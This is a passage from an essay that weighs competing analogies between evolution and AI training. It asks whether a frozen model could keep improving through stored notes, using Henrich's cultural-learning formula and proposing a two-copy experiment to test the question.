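Pope's view is in the first row. If Kulveit's objection is right, that row is hard to defend, because it is hard to be sure the jump was inevitable without knowing what caused it. Mowshowitz granted that if the human outcome was inevitable, people should stop citing it and discuss the mechanisms directly, but he did not think it was quite inevitable. He also sees human history as a series of jumps by both individuals and societies, while Pope sees one large event with one cause.

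Byrnes sides partly with each. He agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to offer detailed lessons. But he thinks Pope explains only how ideas spread, and leaves out how people select the good ones and build on them. He replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago, presses "go" and returns in 2025. No useful evolution happens while she is away, so this is in effect a frozen-evolution experiment. Ev finds ice cream, video games and contraception, none of which she planned. Byrnes adds that she would be even more surprised after another 100,000 years. If the whole effect had come from a one-time release of wasted learning, one might expect progress to level off, and he sees no sign that it will.

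In Ev's story, people go on learning with brains that change every day, which a frozen language model can't do. The story therefore gives much more reason to worry about systems that keep learning on their own than about one whose weights are fixed and whose notes someone deletes.

Pope had said that developers would repeat evolution's pattern only if they gave an inner learner vastly more resources than the outer process and let it run without supervision. A reader later asked whether a newer method, reinforcement learning on very long chains of reasoning, comes close to this, since a model may now write a great deal before each update to its weights. Another reader answered that two differences remain. Training can respond to the content of the reasoning, whereas evolution had no access to an animal's thoughts. The model also keeps everything from its earlier training when it starts a new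 chain of reasoning, while a newborn animal has to learn almost everything again.

### What holds under every mapping

All three mappings support the reader's original remark. Stopping the process that built a mind doesn't reduce the abilities the mind already has, so a frozen model is as capable the day after a halt as the day before, whether we compare it to a person with fixed genes or to an adult who no longer learns. We also can't infer from someone's ability to stop the process how strong a mind it could have built.

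Under both mappings, the place to look for later improvement is in what the system stores outside its weights. Such a store would be the beginning of a culture under Buckman's mapping, while under Pope's it would be more like the diary of someone who can't form new memories. An operator who wants to know whether a frozen system is improving should therefore examine what it stores, who checks that material and whether the material raises the scores of later instances.

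None of the mappings gives a timetable. *Homo sapiens* existed for nearly 300,000 years before anyone farmed, and there is no way to convert those years into hours on a chip. It is even unclear whether some of the differences between models and people would help or hinder progress. Software copies a note perfectly, which would make *a*, the copying loss in Henrich's formula, very small, though a model can still misread or misapply the note. But instances of one model share the same weights and tend to fail in the same places, so their attempts probably vary less than people's do, and a company running thousands of instances can still have fewer distinct learners than a small town. Less variation means a smaller *b* in the formula. With *a* = 7, halving *b* from 1 to 0.5 raises the number of learners needed for any progress from 616 to about 675,000.

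The stronger conclusions depend on the mapping. The prediction that a frozen model could take off as humanity did requires Buckman's mapping and a store of notes that keeps improving, which experiments so far have shown only for narrow kinds of task. The prediction that it will never learn a new field deeply requires Pope's or Byrnes's mapping and the further assumption that notes can't substitute for weight updates. Researchers could test these predictions against each other by having two copies of a model work on the same unfamiliar field for several months, with both keeping notes but only one updating its weights. If the frozen copy kept pace, training would look more like evolution, as Buckman proposes. If it levelled off after a few weeks while the other kept improving, stopping the training would look more like stopping a person from learning.
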